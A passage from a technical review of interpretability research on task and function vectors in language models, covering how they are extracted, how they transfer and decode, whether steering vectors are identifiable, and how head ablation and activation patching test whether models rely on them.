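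Nadaf also tested whether the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors predicts how well one template's vector works in the other template. A preliminary study with three tasks had found that transfer was worse when the vectors were more alike, with a correlation of −0.57. With 12 tasks, the correlation was between −0.20 and +0.13, depending on the model. Task identity alone explained 40 to 59% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and adding the cosine explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

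In many cases the cosine was above 0.80 but the transferred vector gave less than 40% accuracy. The invented example with a shared part of 10 suggests one reason. Nadaf subtracts the zero-shot average but not an average over tasks, so the vector keeps whatever demonstrations add on every task. This shared part can make most cosines high and leave little variation from which to predict anything.

A simpler reason is that some vectors don't work anywhere. Vectors that worked better in their own template also transferred better, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.93. If two vectors fail in their own templates, being similar doesn't help either one transfer. The direction of the task part may still matter, but these results show that a high raw cosine similarity is a poor reason to expect transfer.

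### Instructions instead of demonstrations

A written instruction can convey a task without demonstrations. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson and colleagues adapted the head-sum method to written instructions. They gave Llama-3.1-405B demonstrations of each task and had it write instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals". For each task, they used the five instructions that worked best in the model under study. They averaged each head's output at the last token over prompts that combined one of these instructions with a query.

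Choosing the heads required a prompt without task information. Because an instruction has no answers to shuffle, Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with one of three kinds of text of about the same length: tokens that were equally probable under the model, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. They then selected the 20 heads with the largest average indirect effect.

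Over about 50 tasks, the resulting instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They worked better in post-trained models, which have been further trained to follow instructions, than in the base versions. In three base models, instruction vectors from the post-trained version achieved nearly the same accuracy as in the post-trained version itself. This suggests that those base models could already respond to such a vector but were less able to produce one from an instruction.

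The top 20 heads for demonstrations were mostly different from the top 20 for instructions. The two sets shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Two random sets of 20 heads from the larger model would typically share none or one, so the overlap is small but well above chance.

Some of the difference may come from the baselines. Unlike a prompt with shuffled answers, a random Wikipedia passage shows neither the layout nor the kind of answer, so heads that convey only those things could score well against it. The top heads changed little across the three replacement texts, but all three texts lack the example answers that a shuffled prompt contains. A fairer comparison would score both sets of heads on the same uninformative prompts.

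To see whether the two sets of heads are interchangeable, Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors. Let $\mathcal{A}_D$ be the heads selected with demonstrations and $\mathcal{A}_I$ those selected with instructions, and let $\bar a^{D}$ and $\bar a^{I}$ be a head's average outputs under each kind of prompt. The two mixed vectors are

$$\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_I} \bar a^{D} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_D} \bar a^{I}$$

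Both mixed vectors did worse than the matched vectors, but in most comparisons the one that combined heads selected with instructions and outputs from demonstrations lost less accuracy than the reverse combination. Heads selected with instructions thus remain fairly useful when the prompt contains demonstrations, while heads selected with demonstrations contribute less when it contains an instruction. Vectors from unrelated or low-scoring heads did no better than the baseline, so the result doesn't hold for arbitrary heads. The difference between the mixed vectors may reflect the outputs as well as the choice of heads, because outputs from demonstrations generally produced more effective vectors.

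Adding the demonstration vector and the instruction vector together worked better than adding either alone, except in base Llama-3.1-8B. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that the two contain complementary information. But adding two vectors is also a stronger intervention than adding one, and in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both. It is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from the vectors containing different information.

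They also compared the outputs of the shared heads. Outputs under short and long instructions were more alike than outputs under instructions and demonstrations, and the similarity rose in later layers. Here too, a high cosine similarity could come from a component that these heads write for every task. Subtracting the mean over tasks from the outputs for each kind of prompt would show whether the task-specific parts agree.

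### Separating the labels from the choice between them

In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (October 2026), Horiba, Cho and Yakoh extracted mean-difference vectors from both instructions and demonstrations for classification tasks, in which the model must choose from a few labels. Earlier work had divided such tasks into recognising the task, which includes knowing the possible labels, and learning which inputs go with which label. Horiba and colleagues asked whether a single vector can be split in the same way.

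They start from the model's output step, which scores each token $y$ by comparing the final hidden state with a fixed vector $w_y$. With $K$ labels, they define two kinds of direction:

$$d_{\text{TR}} = \sum_{y} w_y \qquad\qquad d_{\text{TL}}(y) = w_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne y} w_j$$

The first, for task recognition, raises the scores of all the labels together. The second, for task learning, raises one label above the others. For film reviews, these are simply $w_{\text{positive}} + w_{\text{negative}}$ and $w_{\text{positive}} - w_{\text{negative}}$. Horiba and colleagues project the task vector onto these directions and keep whatever is left over as a residual, so that

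$$v = v_{\text{TR}} + v_{\text{TL}} + v_{\perp}$$

They then replace $v$ with $\alpha v_{\text{TR}} + \beta v_{\text{TL}} + v_{\perp}$ and search for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that give the best accuracy on labelled examples. They rescale every candidate vector to the length of the hidden state, so a gain cannot come from a longer vector alone. The table shows accuracy on 500 separate examples per task in Llama 3.1 8B, before and after this adjustment.

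| Task | Vector from instructions | Vector from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.4% → 84.2% | 69.8% → 85.0% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 55.2% → 61.6% | 58.4% → 64.4% |
| Financial news, three sentiments | 45.2% → 63.0% | 61.0% → 62.8% |
| News topics, four labels | 14.8% → 65.8% | 57.6% → 67.6% |

Before the adjustment, vectors from instructions averaged 28.9% accuracy and those from demonstrations 61.7%. Afterwards, they averaged 68.7% and 70.0%, so changing two numbers removed nearly all of the difference. The comparison may exaggerate the initial gap, because Horiba and colleagues chose each layer for its accuracy after the adjustment, and the original vector might have done better at another layer. The search also used labelled examples, so the adjusted vectors are partly trained.

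A likely explanation for the gap is that demonstrations show the model which label words to use, while an instruction may leave it likely to answer with different words. On film reviews, the adjustment worked best in the last layer, just before the output step. In that layer, even the component for task learning pushes every review towards the same label, so it can only correct a bias. The model must still classify each review itself, as it must with the trained vectors that Yang, Cho and colleagues tested on film reviews.

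Interventions with one component at a time mostly had the intended effects. The recognition component changed how strongly the model preferred the labels to other words but barely affected which label it chose. The learning component changed which label the model chose, but it also affected the preference for labels over other words.

The decomposition does not establish that instructions and demonstrations produce the same vector, because Horiba and colleagues use the same label directions for both and do not compare the directions of the original vectors or of the residuals. Searching along random directions also improved accuracy. The label directions were clearly better than random ones for vectors from instructions, but their advantage was smaller for vectors from demonstrations. On a harder test, recognising implied commitments and refusals in Japanese financial statements, the adjustment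 helped Llama 3.2 1B but did almost nothing for Llama 3.1 8B.

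## Checking which task an effective vector performs

Most tests so far count how often the model answers correctly after receiving a vector. A higher count shows that the vector helps, but not that it specifies the intended task, because a different task can share some of the same answers.

An experiment with the months of the year, described in a forum post in August 2026, shows how misleading such a count can be. The experimenters tested only one model, Llama-3.2-3B, on one family of tasks, so the result is better evidence that this error can happen than of how often it does.

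### Twelve vectors for shifting a month

Each task was to move a month forward by $k$ places, with $k$ from 0 to 11. When $k$ is 3, March becomes June and November becomes February. The experimenters built a head-sum function vector for each shift, first from prompts that used all twelve months and then from prompts restricted to nine, six or four of them. They wanted to test whether the twelve vectors form a circle, as a model's representations of the months do. They found no circle, but the restricted sets, meant as controls, gave an unexpected result.

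All the vectors passed three common checks. The model could perform the shifts when it saw demonstrations. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts, 50 in each, were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for the restricted sets. Inserting the vectors also raised zero-shot accuracy. Even the vectors from September to December, the worst set, raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26 and made the right answer 3.3 times as likely.

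The outputs themselves looked very different. Vectors from the six-month and four-month sets tended to make the model name a month next to the query, whatever the shift. Given the vector for a shift of five and the query "March", for example, such a model would answer "February" or "April" instead of "August". The experimenters measured this with a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{right answers} - \text{neighbouring months}}{\text{all answers}}$$

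If 100 insertions give 30 right answers, 50 neighbours and 20 other outputs, the margin is −0.20. The margin ranges from −1, when the vector always gives a neighbour, to +1, when it always performs the shift. The experimenters averaged the margin over shifts of 2 to 10. They left out shifts of 1 and 11, where a neighbour is the right answer, and a shift of 0, where the right answer is the query itself.

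| Months in the demonstrations | Distinct months per prompt | Model's accuracy with demonstrations, weakest shift | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

When the September-to-December vectors were tested on queries from those same four months, every output was a neighbour. Stored demonstration pairs would have helped most on these queries, so the vectors' errors probably don't come from storing those pairs and failing on other months. None of the 672 layer and strength settings gave the faulty vectors a positive margin.

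### Why the average hid the error

Without a vector, the model repeats the query. This is right only for a shift of 0, so accuracy over the twelve shifts is 1/12, or 0.083. If the vectors for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 work and the other nine fail completely, accuracy is 3/12, or 0.25. The measured accuracy was 0.26, so nearly all of the gain can come from shifts 1 and 11, for which naming a neighbour is correct.

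The same arithmetic shows that the vectors' effects must depend at least partly on the shift. If all twelve made the model choose equally between the two neighbours, only the vectors for shifts of 1 and 11 would ever give correct answers, each half the time, and accuracy would stay at 0.083. Those two vectors must therefore mostly push the model in the correct direction. The others might do so too. Across all the outputs, the earlier and later neighbours were about equally common, as we would expect if short shifts gave the next month and long shifts gave the previous one. The vectors would then have kept the direction of the shift but lost its distance. Testing this would require separate counts for each shift, because the margin does not distinguish between the two neighbours.

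The other two checks could not have detected the problem. Accuracy with demonstrations measures the model's ability, not the vector's content. The stability check shows only that the same procedure gives the same vector twice, which can happen even when the vector is wrong. The restricted sets were slightly more stable than the full set, whose cosine similarity was 0.98. A component common to all twelve shifts also made up 80 to 95% of the vectors, so two extractions could closely match because of that component alone.

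The common component may also explain why the experimenters' two thresholds for chance differed so much. They calculated one from randomly generated data and the other from the real vectors with their shift labels shuffled. In two tests, the threshold from random data was about 150 times lower than the one from shuffled vectors, and in another it was 100 times higher. Shuffling keeps the common component and removes only the link between vector and shift, so it is the better comparison for a claim about which shift a vector carries.

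The margin can't be calculated until someone has thought of the rival task, and these experimenters did so only after reading the outputs. Different behaviour can also produce the same margin. For example, the full set's +0.35 could mean 35% right answers and no neighbours, or 60% right answers and 25% neighbours. Publishing the most common wrong answers for each task would reveal more and require no extra runs of the model.

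### How varied the demonstrations were

The experimenters attribute the failure to the number of distinct months in a prompt. Every prompt had the same number of demonstrations, so prompts with fewer distinct months repeated them more often. They suggest that these prompts leave the task underdetermined, and that "name a neighbouring month" is the nearest familiar alternative.

This is hard to reconcile with the model's own answers. Given the same kinds of prompt, the model performed the shifts better than with all twelve months, and it was no less accurate on months that never appeared in the demonstrations. The model had evidently inferred the shift, but the vector did not contain it. Perhaps the model compared the query directly with the demonstrated pairs, or used heads outside the selected group.

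Variety may not be the only cause, because the four sets that failed all consisted of consecutive months, unlike the nine-month set. Testing a set of six months spread around the year would separate the two explanations. The experimenters also tried the hidden-state task vector, but it failed on the middle shifts even when the demonstrations used every month, so we don't know whether the effect is specific to head sums.

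### Reading the vector as words

Decoding the vector into tokens might also identify the task. Hendel and colleagues got words such as "English" and "alphabet" this way. But a vector that decodes to the names of months could belong to any of the twelve month-shift tasks, because they all have the same set of answers.

Todd and colleagues decoded their head-sum function vectors for six tasks in GPT-J. For most tasks, the decoded tokens indicated what kind of word the answer should be. The capital-city vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", the past-tense vector gave "received" and "changed", and the plural vector gave "cards" and "stocks". The antonym vector gave words related to reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", while the English-to-French vector gave mostly nonsense.

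They then tested whether this vocabulary was enough to recreate a working vector. They kept the decoded probabilities of the top 100 tokens and optimised a new vector to decode to the same distribution. They repeated this with all of the roughly 50,000 tokens and inserted each new vector into zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
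| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The rebuilt vectors matched their target distributions almost perfectly, but most performed much worse than the originals. The top 100 tokens were not nearly enough for any task, though they came closest for capital cities, where results varied widely between runs.

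The results for all tokens need more careful interpretation. GPT-J's hidden state has 4,096 entries and the output step computes about 50,000 scores from them, so an exact match of every score would normally determine the vector's direction. But the optimisation gave the most weight to likely tokens, so two vectors could have almost the same decoded probabilities and still differ in directions that matter to later layers. The output step is also designed for the last hidden state, whereas a function vector enters about a third of the way through the model.

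Nadaf found even less readable vocabulary in mean-difference vectors. The top 50 tokens for the most accurate vectors still included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, correct answers made up 0.3 to 3.5% of those tokens, depending on the model. The vector for naming a word's first letter was a partial exception, since about 82% of its top tokens in base Llama-3.1-8B were single characters, though not the correct letters for particular words.

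Nadaf presents this as a replication of the earlier result, but the two sets of projections differ. Todd and colleagues could usually recognise the kind of answer in theirs, while Nadaf's were mostly fragments. One likely reason is that Nadaf's zero-shot prompts name the task, so subtracting their average may remove information about the kind of answer, which a raw sum of head outputs would keep. Nadaf's scoring is also stricter, because a token counts only if it matches an answer in the task's own list, so a vector that decoded to plurals outside that list would score zero.

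Both studies nevertheless show that a vector can work even when its projection is incoherent, so incoherence is no reason to reject it. A readable projection also doesn't identify the task, since "Paris" and "London" would fit many tasks besides naming a capital.

### Can the answer be read before the vector arrives?

Nadaf also used the logit lens to test whether the model's hidden states already contain the right answer in an ordinary zero-shot run. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. A task's answers count as readable if, at the best layer, the first token of the right answer is among the top ten tokens for more than 10% of queries. A vector counts as working if it gives more than 10% accuracy. The table counts the 72 combinations of task and model.

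| | Vector works | Vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected to find many cases in which the answer was readable but the vector failed, but found only three, all in Mistral models. In ten cases, the vector worked although the answer was not readable. One of these was naming capitals in base Llama-3.1-8B, where one template's vector, inserted at layer 4, gave 88% accuracy, while the answer was never readable with the lens for more than 5.6% of queries.

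The lens was applied to a run without the vector. After the last layer, the lens reading is the same as the model's output, and without the vector this model named only 8% of capitals correctly. We would not expect to find the answer in the hidden states when the model does not go on to output it. The gap therefore shows mainly that the vector supplied something the zero-shot prompt did not.

The two measurements also score answers differently. The accuracy test accepts the right answer anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens test checks only the first. Nadaf applied the lens again after inserting the capital-city vector, and still found the answer for at most 7.8% of queries at any layer. The model names 88% of capitals in the accuracy test, so unless the insertion was much weaker in the lens test, either the model usually wrote something else first or the lens test checked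 for a different token for the same city.

The scoring is even looser for first letters, which account for three of the ten cases. If any output that contains the letter counts as correct, a model could be marked correct for repeating the whole word. The rule for deciding which vectors are effective is also unclear. In base Llama, the vectors for hypernyms averaged 8.5% accuracy, below the threshold, but this case is still among the ten, apparently because one template reached 40%.

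In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, by contrast, inserting the vector for object colours raised the lens's success rate from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write the answer into the hidden state, while those in Llama and Gemma change how later layers process it. Differences in where the models place the answer in their output could explain part of this contrast.

### Stronger decoders

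A logit lens can fail because earlier layers represent the same information in a different form from the last layer. Nadaf tested this with a version of the tuned lens that adjusts each entry of the hidden state by a learned scale and offset before decoding it. This made the answer readable in only one of 14 cases. The main comparison starts from ten cases rather than 14, and Nadaf does not explain the difference.

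This version of the tuned lens cannot rotate the hidden state. Nadaf's check rules out a simple change of scale, but it would miss a rotation, and Yang, Cho and colleagues found that their trained vectors for early layers decoded to relevant words only after one.

The other check was a probe, a small neural network trained to predict the answer from the hidden state and tested on words it had not seen in training. To measure how well a probe could do without information about the particular word, Nadaf trained a second one on shuffled answers and required the real probe to beat it by at least five percentage points. Five of the original ten cases became readable. The clearest success was for first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, where the probe reached 91.2% and the shuffled control 34.6%.

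The five remaining cases are weak evidence that the information is absent.

- Three are object colours in different models. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can put them all in its top ten without knowing anything about the object. The shuffled controls scored between 88 and 99%, which left the real probes almost no room to do better.
- One is first letters in base Llama, where the probe scored 33.1% and the control 30.9%. Ten letters chosen at random would include the right one about 38% of the time.
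- One is synonyms in Mistral, where the probe scored 4.9%. But the probe also did badly on word tasks that the simple lens could read. For antonyms in base Llama it scored 7.9%, compared with 62.1% for the lens, probably because most of the answers in the test were words it had never been trained to produce.

This doesn't affect the finding that effective vectors can have incoherent projections, because that finding is about the vector, not the zero-shot hidden state. But the probe results don't show that the model performs these tasks using information that no decoder could find.

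### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that performs exactly the right task may not be the only one that does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can never single out one steering vector, meaning a vector that someone adds to a hidden state to change the output. For a small insertion, the output scores $o$ change roughly in proportion to the vector $v$:

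$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

Here $o_0$ contains the scores without the vector, $\alpha$ is the strength, and the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each score is to each entry of the hidden state. Now suppose there is a direction $v_0$ to which the output is insensitive, so that $Jv_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Adding $v_0$ changes the vector but not the output. For example, if a hidden state has two entries and the output depends only on the first, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.37. Any number could replace the 5, so infinitely many vectors have this effect.

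The algebra works only if some direction has no effect on the output. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than entries in its hidden state, so the shape of $J$ does not guarantee such a direction. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ would have to have no effect on the output for any prompt in the test. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that $J$ is effectively sensitive to far fewer directions than it could be. As evidence, they report that hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had only about 60 significant directions of variation out of 4,096 over 200 prompts. But hidden states from 200 prompts cannot vary in more than 199 directions, and a direction in which they rarely vary may still affect the output strongly.

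They tested five traits of style and attitude, including formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They extracted a mean-difference vector for each trait from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added a random direction at right angles to it, and used classifiers to score the resulting text. The average change in score over ten random directions was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they treat a change as negligible. But in a further test with several kinds of prompt, the changes reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute these larger changes to noisy classifiers.

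A more direct test measured how far the next-token scores moved. In Qwen, the formality vector shifted these scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a direction of the same length at right angles to it shifted them by a further 40.9. Across the five traits, the extra direction had 85 to 105% of the steering vector's effect in Qwen and 54 to 84% in Llama. These extra directions changed the output a good deal while leaving the classifier's score for the trait much the same.

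Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the result differently, because replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length changed the scores even more, by 57.8 for formality in Qwen. But the replacement removes one effect and adds another. If the two are unrelated, they should combine like the shorter sides of a right triangle, giving $\sqrt{43.7^2 + 40.9^2}$, or about 59.9. This is close to the measured 57.8, so the added direction seems to have been about as disruptive as any other random direction.

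The paper acknowledges several limits. Its proof assumes that the output responds linearly, and does not cover the full model. The experiments tested two models, only at middle layers, and did not confirm that the directions in which hidden states barely vary are the ones that do not affect the output. The paper also leaves open whether extra requirements, such as sparsity, could single out one vector. It stresses that steering works and that the problem is what one can infer from it.

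For task vectors, a weaker version of the conclusion holds without assuming linearity. If the model gives "slow" a clearly higher probability than every other token, a small enough change to the vector in any direction will leave the answer the same. Many vectors therefore always give the same accuracy on a finite set of queries. Comparing full probabilities and using more varied queries rules out some of these vectors, but may leave more than one.

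This means that two vectors with a low cosine similarity may perform the same task, and that success after insertion cannot show which direction the model uses when it has demonstrations. The choice of vector is still not arbitrary, because a fixed extraction method applied to fixed prompts gives one result, and the hidden-state task vector did occur in an actual run. Vectors for different tasks can also be distinguished. The experimenters could easily tell the month vectors apart once they looked at the outputs for each shift.

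## Checking whether the model itself relies on the vector

Even if a vector makes the model perform exactly the intended task, it may do so through a mechanism that the model doesn't use when given demonstrations.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an example where they know one route the model can use. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They found this bit in a 16-dimensional part of the hidden state and flipped it there, without changing the written text. In one version of the task, the model then applied the next move to the flipped state 80% of the time, compared with about 2% after similar changes in random directions.

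A head-sum function vector produced the intended next state almost as often, on 64.3% of held-out examples, but only 5.7 to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16-dimensional part. Two quite different changes to the hidden state therefore had similar effects on the answer. The experiment does not rule out that later layers convert the function vector into the usual form.

### Three tests of reliance and their faults

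The most common test is to remove attention heads during an ordinary run with demonstrations. An experimenter can replace a head's output with zeros, with its average over many tasks, or with its output on another prompt. Using zeros also deletes whatever the head writes on every prompt, which may leave later layers with a state unlike any they normally process. Using an average over tasks keeps this shared part and removes the part specific to the task.

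Removing a head can make it look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when experimenters disable one attention layer, another can compensate. Suppose head A raises the log-odds of "slow" by 2, and head B contributes nothing while A is present but 1.5 when A is missing. Removing A then lowers the log-odds by only 0.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured such compensation for single heads in Pythia-1B and found it common in later layers but incomplete. It occurred even in the last layer, where no heads or perceptrons follow, so later components cannot explain all of it. Wang found that a group of heads can also look unimportant because some support the right answer and others suppress it.

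Removing a head can also exaggerate its role in a task, because the model may depend on the head for something more general, such as keeping track of the prompt's layout. Experimenters therefore compare the damage with that from removing random heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) draws the same number of random heads from each layer as there are heads under test, so that a difference in depth cannot explain the result. Experimenters can also check how much the removal damages other tasks.

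Another test leaves the heads alone and removes the vector from the hidden state. Plain subtraction assumes that the ordinary run contains the vector at full strength. If it contains only a fifth of the vector, subtraction leaves −0.8 of it, which pushes the model away from the task. A safer operation is

$$h' = h - \big[(h - m)\cdot u\big]\,u$$

Here $u$ is the vector scaled to length 1 and $m$ is the mean hidden state over many tasks. The new state has the average component along $u$, whatever the original state's component was. But the model may also store the same information in other directions or at other tokens, and other tasks may depend on $u$ too.

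In the remaining test, experimenters swap activations between runs. If the selected heads carry the task, replacing their outputs on an antonym prompt with their outputs from a translation prompt should make the model translate. Swapping is more informative than removal because damage alone would rarely produce a correct translation. However, the outputs may also carry the source prompt's answer or general context. Experimenters can check for this with source prompts that share only the task or only the answer. In their conflicting-task test, Hendel and colleagues swap a whole hidden state in this way.

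### Function-vector heads and induction heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two kinds of attention head by removing each from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and function-vector heads have a high average indirect effect.

To score induction, Yin and Steinhardt gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. If "K" followed "B" in the first copy, the score measures how much a head attends to that "K" from the second "B". Because the tokens are random, a head can score well only by following the repetition.

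The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. But the scores were related, since in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads with fairly high function-vector scores.

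To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They removed 1 to 20% of all heads, replacing each removed head's output with its average over the tasks. They ranked the function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The gap widened as models grew. When heads with both properties were not excluded, removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random ones, so the heads with both properties probably caused much of that loss.

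These results challenge an earlier view that induction heads drive in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) supported that view partly with experiments that removed heads from small models. But it measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, not by accuracy on a demonstrated task. A known problem with this measure is that it can rise even when the model has got no better at using context, because removing a head can make ordinary prediction worse and leave more for context to improve.

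Yin and Steinhardt also used this measure for their removals. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads now had the larger effect, although the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using one name for two abilities.

The choice of measure doesn't explain every earlier result. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) found that removing even a few induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that results like this come from induction heads that also behave like function-vector heads. This is plausible, but they did not test either model, and completing a repeated pattern may depend more on copying than translating a word does.

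The comparison also favours function-vector heads because of how the heads are selected. Yin and Steinhardt select function-vector heads by how much they raise the probability of right answers in prompts with demonstrations, which is close to what the removal test measures. They select induction heads by how those heads attend to random tokens. Ranking heads on some tasks and testing them on others keeps the selection from fitting particular tasks, but it does not remove this advantage. The experiment is good evidence that larger models rely on the selected heads, but weaker evidence about what those heads compute.

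In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores started with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction helps the model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, though they acknowledge that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

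*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that suppresses copying. One version lowered accuracy on a copying test by 66% and another by 89%, but the models still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Strong copying therefore seems unnecessary for such tasks, though the copying that remained may have been enough to help the models learn them.

### Comparing an inserted vector with the model's own states

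Removing heads tests whether the model needs them, but not whether an inserted vector resembles anything the model computes in an ordinary run. Shih and colleagues tested for this resemblance using head-sum function vectors for past tenses in Qwen2.5-7B and for English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the tasks, layers and insertion strengths because the vectors worked well with them.

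For each of 64 new queries per model, they wrote one prompt with ten correct demonstrations and another with the same answers shuffled. Every intervention took place on the shuffled prompt, at its last token. They measured how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong answer from the same task. As a reference, they replaced the hidden state with the one from the correct prompt, after the insertion layer and again after every later layer. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 queries. The effect of an intervention $c$ is then

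$$E(c) = \frac{\text{average gain from } c}{\text{average gain from the reference}}$$

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means as much as the reference.

They also inserted other directions, scaled to the same length as the function vector. Without these comparisons, a success might show only that inserting any long enough vector changes the answer.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
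|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Same length: this query's own difference between correct and shuffled states | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Same length: average of such differences over other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Same length: function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Same length: random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
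| Replacement with the state from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

In Llama, only the vector for the right task had a clear positive effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked at least as well, and the differences between the structured directions were well within the uncertainty. Because each model was tested on only one task, the difference between the two results may come from the tasks rather than the models.

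The Qwen result is puzzling because each past-tense answer is compared only with another past-tense answer, so a general push towards past tenses would not help. Perhaps any large structured vector weakens the influence of the shuffled demonstrations, and the model then relies on the obvious link between the query and its past tense. If so, the vector for another task should lose its effect in a zero-shot prompt.

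The last two rows suggest that the vectors do not recreate what the model does by itself at that layer. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between correct and shuffled states in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural length, the vectors had almost no effect, and the model's own state had almost none either.

However, the insertion layers were 7 in Qwen and 8 in Llama, while the heads that supplied the vectors were in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. Those heads had not yet written anything at the point of insertion, so the model's own state may have failed there because it did not yet contain the task information. The ratios of 77 and 26 may be so high for the same reason. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model could construct a task state in a later layer. Replacing the state just after the selected heads would be a fairer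 test. Hendel and colleagues, who chose the layer where replacement worked best, did get models to switch tasks by replacing a single state.

These results are therefore compatible with those of Yin and Steinhardt. A model may rely on what its function-vector heads write in the middle layers, even though the usual insertion adds a much stronger version of that output to an earlier layer, where it would never appear without the insertion.

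### Subtracting the vector again and changing the labels

Shih and colleagues also tested whether later layers soon turn an inserted vector into a task representation that no longer depends on it. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one, leaving only the changes made by the layers in between. If those changes already represented the task, the vector's effect on the output should remain after the subtraction.

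The test covered seven vectors per model, drawn from four word tasks. Subtracting the vector early eliminated the task-specific effect in all 14 cases. Much of the effect survived only when the subtraction was delayed until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. By then, comparison directions also had lasting effects on the answer, so survival at that depth is not specific to the task. These results are evidence against the idea that the model quickly converts the vector into a task state that persists without it.

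The test is less decisive when the vector is very long. If the layers in between have already removed a fifth of the vector, subtracting all of it overshoots by a fifth of its length. For the past-tense vector in Qwen, that overshoot is about 15 times the natural difference between correct and shuffled states, and might hide a task representation that had formed.

The other experiment tested whether the vector merely tells the model to give the correct answer, whatever that is. The prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and a second version reversed the assignment. Let $g_0$ be the vector's push towards label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is right, and $g_1$ the same push when label 1 is right. Then

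$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

A signal for "the correct answer" would push towards label 0 in one version and away from it in the other. For example, if $g_0 = 1$ and $g_1 = -1$, then $S = 1$ and $T = 0$. A fixed preference for label 0 would give $S = 0$ and a positive $T$.

The averages were $S = -0.315$ and $T = -1.094$ in Qwen, and $S = -0.250$ and $T = 0.225$ in Llama. On average, then, the vectors pushed Qwen towards label 1 under both assignments, and more strongly when label 1 was wrong. Without the vectors, Qwen followed the assignment 93.3% of the time and Llama 70.3%, so the models could usually do the relabelled task.

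The result rules out an abstract signal for correctness, but the vectors may still carry their original tasks. A vector for "translate into Spanish" should make Spanish words more likely, and there is no reason to expect it to do the same for the label that the prompt attaches to a Spanish word.

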